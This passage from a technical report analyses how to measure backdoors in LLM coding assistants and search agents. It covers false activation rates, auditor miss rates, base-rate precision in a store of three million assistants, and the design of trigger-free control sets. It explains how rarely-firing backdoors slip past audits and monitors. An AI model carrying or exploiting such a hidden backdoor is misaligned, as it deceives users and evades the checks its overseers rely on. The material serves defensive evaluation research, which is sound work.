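| 0.37% (upper limit for 0 of 1,000) | 96% | 69% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% (5 of 5,000) | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The rows that use an upper limit follow a simple rule. If m trigger-free inputs produced no false activations, putting the upper limit on f into the formula with an FNR of 1 gives:

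P(unexposed, at the upper limit) = 0.025^(n/m)

When n equals m, the result is always 2.5%. To claim at least a 90% probability of no false activations in n uses, even at the upper limit, a researcher needs m to be about 35 times n. For 1,000 uses, the researcher needs about 35,000 trigger-free inputs with no false activations.

The formula assumes that uses are independent, but often they aren't. The coding assistants ran at a temperature of zero, so the same input should nearly always give the same output. Suppose the backdoor misfires every time on seven of 27 kinds of request and never on the other 20. A programmer who always sends the same kind of request then has a 20/27, or 74%, chance of never seeing a false activation, while the formula gives 5% after ten uses. Messages in one conversation also depend on each other. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes how trigger words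 left in a conversation's history can activate the backdoor again on later messages that contain none.

It also assumes that the user recognizes every false activation. If the user recognizes each one with probability r, then f × r replaces f. With a false activation rate of 7/27 and an r of 10%, 77% of backdoors would still be unnoticed after ten uses. A user may also mistake a benign assistant for a backdoored one. The benign assistants answered "safe" on up to one in 27 trigger-free inputs. If an assistant had an error rate of 1/27, a user who took every wrong "safe" as proof of a backdoor would have about a 31% chance of wrongly concluding within ten uses that it had one.

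The formula holds for one backdoor with its own FNR and false activation rate, but multiplying averages over many backdoors can give a very different answer. Suppose half of all backdoors always pass the audit and never activate falsely, while the other half never pass and have a false activation rate of 20%. The average FNR is 0.5 and the average false activation rate is 10%, so the formula gives 17% unexposed after ten uses. The true share is 50%, because the backdoors that pass the audit are the same ones that never activate falsely.

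Triggered uses need a further factor. For k triggered uses, under the same assumptions, the probability is:

P(unexposed) = FNR × (1 − f)^n × (1 − ASR)^k

With an ASR of 0.945, one triggered use exposes at least 94.5% of the backdoors to a user who would recognize the output. The assumption of recognition matters so much because an attacker who wants a high ASR depends on users not recognizing the output.

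### The base-rate problem in a store of three million assistants

As with the human reviewers, the share of an auditor's alarms that are correct depends on how common backdoors are. According to *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, OpenAI's GPT Store has hosted over three million customized assistants. Nobody knows how many have a backdoor. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 does, and that the store audits three million instructions with an FNR of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

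| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Clean | 29,970 | 2,967,030 | 2,997,000 |
| Total | 32,370 | 2,967,630 | 3,000,000 |

The auditor catches 2,400 backdoored assistants and wrongly flags about 30,000 clean ones, so 7.4% of its flags are correct. Spending ten minutes on each flagged instruction would take a person about 5,400 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

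In general, if p is the share of backdoored items and a is the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are correct:

Precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)a]

The classic account of this problem in computer security is *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

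In Axelsson's example, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a detector can achieve, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm. Axelsson acknowledged that the numbers of intrusions and records were assumptions, and the 1 in 1,000 for the store is also an assumption. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

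| Assumption changed | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 29,970 | 7.4% |
| FNR of 0 instead of 0.2 | 3,000 | 29,970 | 9.1% |
| FNR of 0.8 instead of 0.2 | 600 | 29,970 | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 2,400 | 2,997 | 44% |
| 1 in 100 backdoored | 24,000 | 29,700 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 backdoored | 24 | 30,000 | 0.08% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold makes an alarm six times as likely to be correct, while reducing the FNR to zero barely changes that likelihood. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.08%. Showing that an auditor meets this limit would take about 4,600 clean instructions with no false alarms. The studies of coding assistants and agent skills had at most a few dozen clean items.

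The base rate also explains why a detector that does well in a test can raise mostly false alarms in use. About a third of the tool calls in the pool that Pallakonda and colleagues used were malicious. The monitor they recommend caught all of them with a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, so about 96% of its alarms were correct. If 1 call in 10,000 were malicious, the same rates would make about 0.6% of its alarms correct, or one in 175. The classifier alone has a false-alarm rate of 16.35%, which the researchers consider too high to deploy, and at that base rate about one in 1,600 of its alarms would be correct.

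A second check on the flagged items can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. In the store, a second auditor with the same error rates would keep 1,920 of the 2,400 backdoored assistants and about 300 of the 29,970 clean ones, so 86% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the combined FNR would rise to 36%. If both auditors react to conditional rules, they would make many of the same mistakes, and the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

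The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* points out that a false alarm sent to reviewers delays a harmless item and takes up their time, but that automatic blocking would suppress speech or deny someone a service. A store that removed every flagged assistant in the first example would remove more than 12 legitimate ones for each backdoored one.

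*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returned to Axelsson's argument and called for as much analysis of false positives as of true positives. The store would do this by sorting the 30,000 false alarms by cause. If most of them came from instructions with legitimate conditions, the platform would know which clean controls its tests had lacked. Axelsson warned that making a pattern more general to catch more attacks also makes it match more harmless activity, and an auditor that looks for any behaviour tied to a condition uses a very general pattern.

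A clean verdict is easy to overrate for the same reason. Of the assistants that pass the audit in the example, 99.98% are clean, but 99.9% were clean before anyone audited them. The fair comparison is between the probability of a backdoor before and after the audit. Passing multiplies the odds of a backdoor by:

FNR / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.2 / 0.99 ≈ 0.20

So a pass makes a backdoor about five times less likely. For an auditor with an FNR of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the factor is exactly 1, so a pass provides no information.

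Trigger-free uses that don't produce the target output add evidence in the same way. If a clean system never gives that output, each such use multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 1 − f, where f is the false activation rate. At a rate of 0.1%, 100 of these uses would lower the odds by only about 10%, so a long record of normal behaviour is little reassurance against a backdoor that rarely activates without its trigger.

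### Choosing clean controls

The first task is to make sure that the clean inputs contain no trigger, since even an ordinary word can be one. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies backdoors in the retriever, the program that finds documents for a search agent. One backdoor responds to the word "author". The researchers collected 90 unaltered questions containing this word, such as questions asking who the author of a book is. Answers scored 13.9 to 34.7 points lower on F1, here a measure of answer quality, with the backdoored retrievers than with the original ones. In a general control set, these questions would have looked like false activations. The paper treats them as triggered inputs and leaves the trigger-free entry blank.

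Searching only for the exact trigger text can miss inputs that set off the backdoor. In one model tested for *AGENTQ*, the ASR stayed within about 0.15 of its original value when the researchers changed the trigger's capitals, punctuation or position, or paraphrased its main words. Only paraphrasing the whole surrounding sentence lowered the ASR by more than that. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which variants to treat as the trigger and apply that definition to the whole context, including earlier messages and tool results. Inputs that meet the definition count as triggered. Reporting their share of an unfiltered sample is also useful, because it estimates how often ordinary users would set off the backdoor.

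The remaining inputs should range from everyday requests to near-triggers. For the "author" backdoor, they might look like this:

| Kind of input | Example | What false activations would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | How tall is Mount Everest? | The backdoor disturbs searches in general |
| Same task | Who painted *Guernica*? | It responds to any question about who made something |
| Near-trigger, same meaning | Who wrote *Dracula*? | It responds to the subject of authorship |
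| Near-trigger, similar spelling | Which authority regulates British railways? | It responds to part of the word |

Researchers should report a separate rate for each kind, since a pooled rate depends on how many of each are in the set. The last example also shows that a careless text search can err in both directions. Searching for the letters "author" would remove the question about railways, which is the kind of clean input the test needs.

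Controls for an auditor also need to vary in features unrelated to the trigger. *SpecGuard* found that its false alarms came mostly from short answers, which its second model predicted less well. Across 1,200 clean queries, the correlation between an answer's length and how well the second model predicted it was 0.53. A control set of long-essay requests would have hidden most of that problem. When the controls are clean models, their training needs to vary too. Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two clean models because of how they were trained, and they exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%.

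Next, a benign system that matches the backdoored one in everything except the backdoor should run on the same inputs. Researchers can then compare the two input by input, which is more informative than comparing totals. For vulnerability detection, a backdoored assistant gave the target output on seven of 27 trigger-free inputs, and a benign one did so on at most one. If the benign assistant did so on one input, and that input was among the same seven, the assistants differ on six inputs, and only the backdoored one gave the target output on those six. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time (a two-sided sign test). If it was a different input, the figure is 7%. The published totals are the same in both cases, so researchers should release the results for each input.

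Test items should also be separate from the items used for selection. For vulnerability detection, *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* has 47 samples and mentions 20 validation samples from the same collection. The remaining 27 match the denominators of the published rates, which suggests that the researchers kept the inputs apart. They apparently used the same auditor for selection and testing. A researcher with several auditors could reserve one for the final test and repeat the experiment, reserving a different one each time. Detectors need the same separation. Axelsson objected to a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors because its low false-alarm rates came from systems whose developers had already seen very similar data.

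The number of control inputs should follow from the rate that the researcher wants to rule out. If f₀ is that rate and no events occur, the required number is:

m = ln(0.025) / ln(1 − f₀) ≈ 3.7 / f₀

This gives 36 inputs for a limit of 10%, 72 for 5% and 368 for 1%. Each kind of input needs its own full set, so ruling out 1% on four kinds takes 1,472 inputs. Planning on no false activations is also unwise, because a backdoor whose true rate is 0.05% would produce at least one 84% of the time in the 3,688 inputs needed to rule out 0.1%. Allowing for one false activation raises the requirement to about 5,570 inputs.

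Where the baseline is not zero, the aim is to distinguish two rates, and that takes more data. If b is the baseline and f the false activation rate, an approximate formula for the number of inputs per system, without input-by-input matching, is:

m ≈ 7.85 × [b(1 − b) + f(1 − f)] / (f − b)²

A researcher needs about 250 inputs for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a false activation rate of 10% and a baseline of 3.7% at the usual 5% significance level. That is around nine times as many as the vulnerability-detection test had.

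These numbers are counts of independent items of the kind the rate describes, which for an FNR means different backdoors. To show that an auditor misses fewer than 10% of backdoors, a researcher needs to test it on at least 36 different backdoors, and it must detect all of them. Having the auditor read the same backdoor several times does not lower this minimum.
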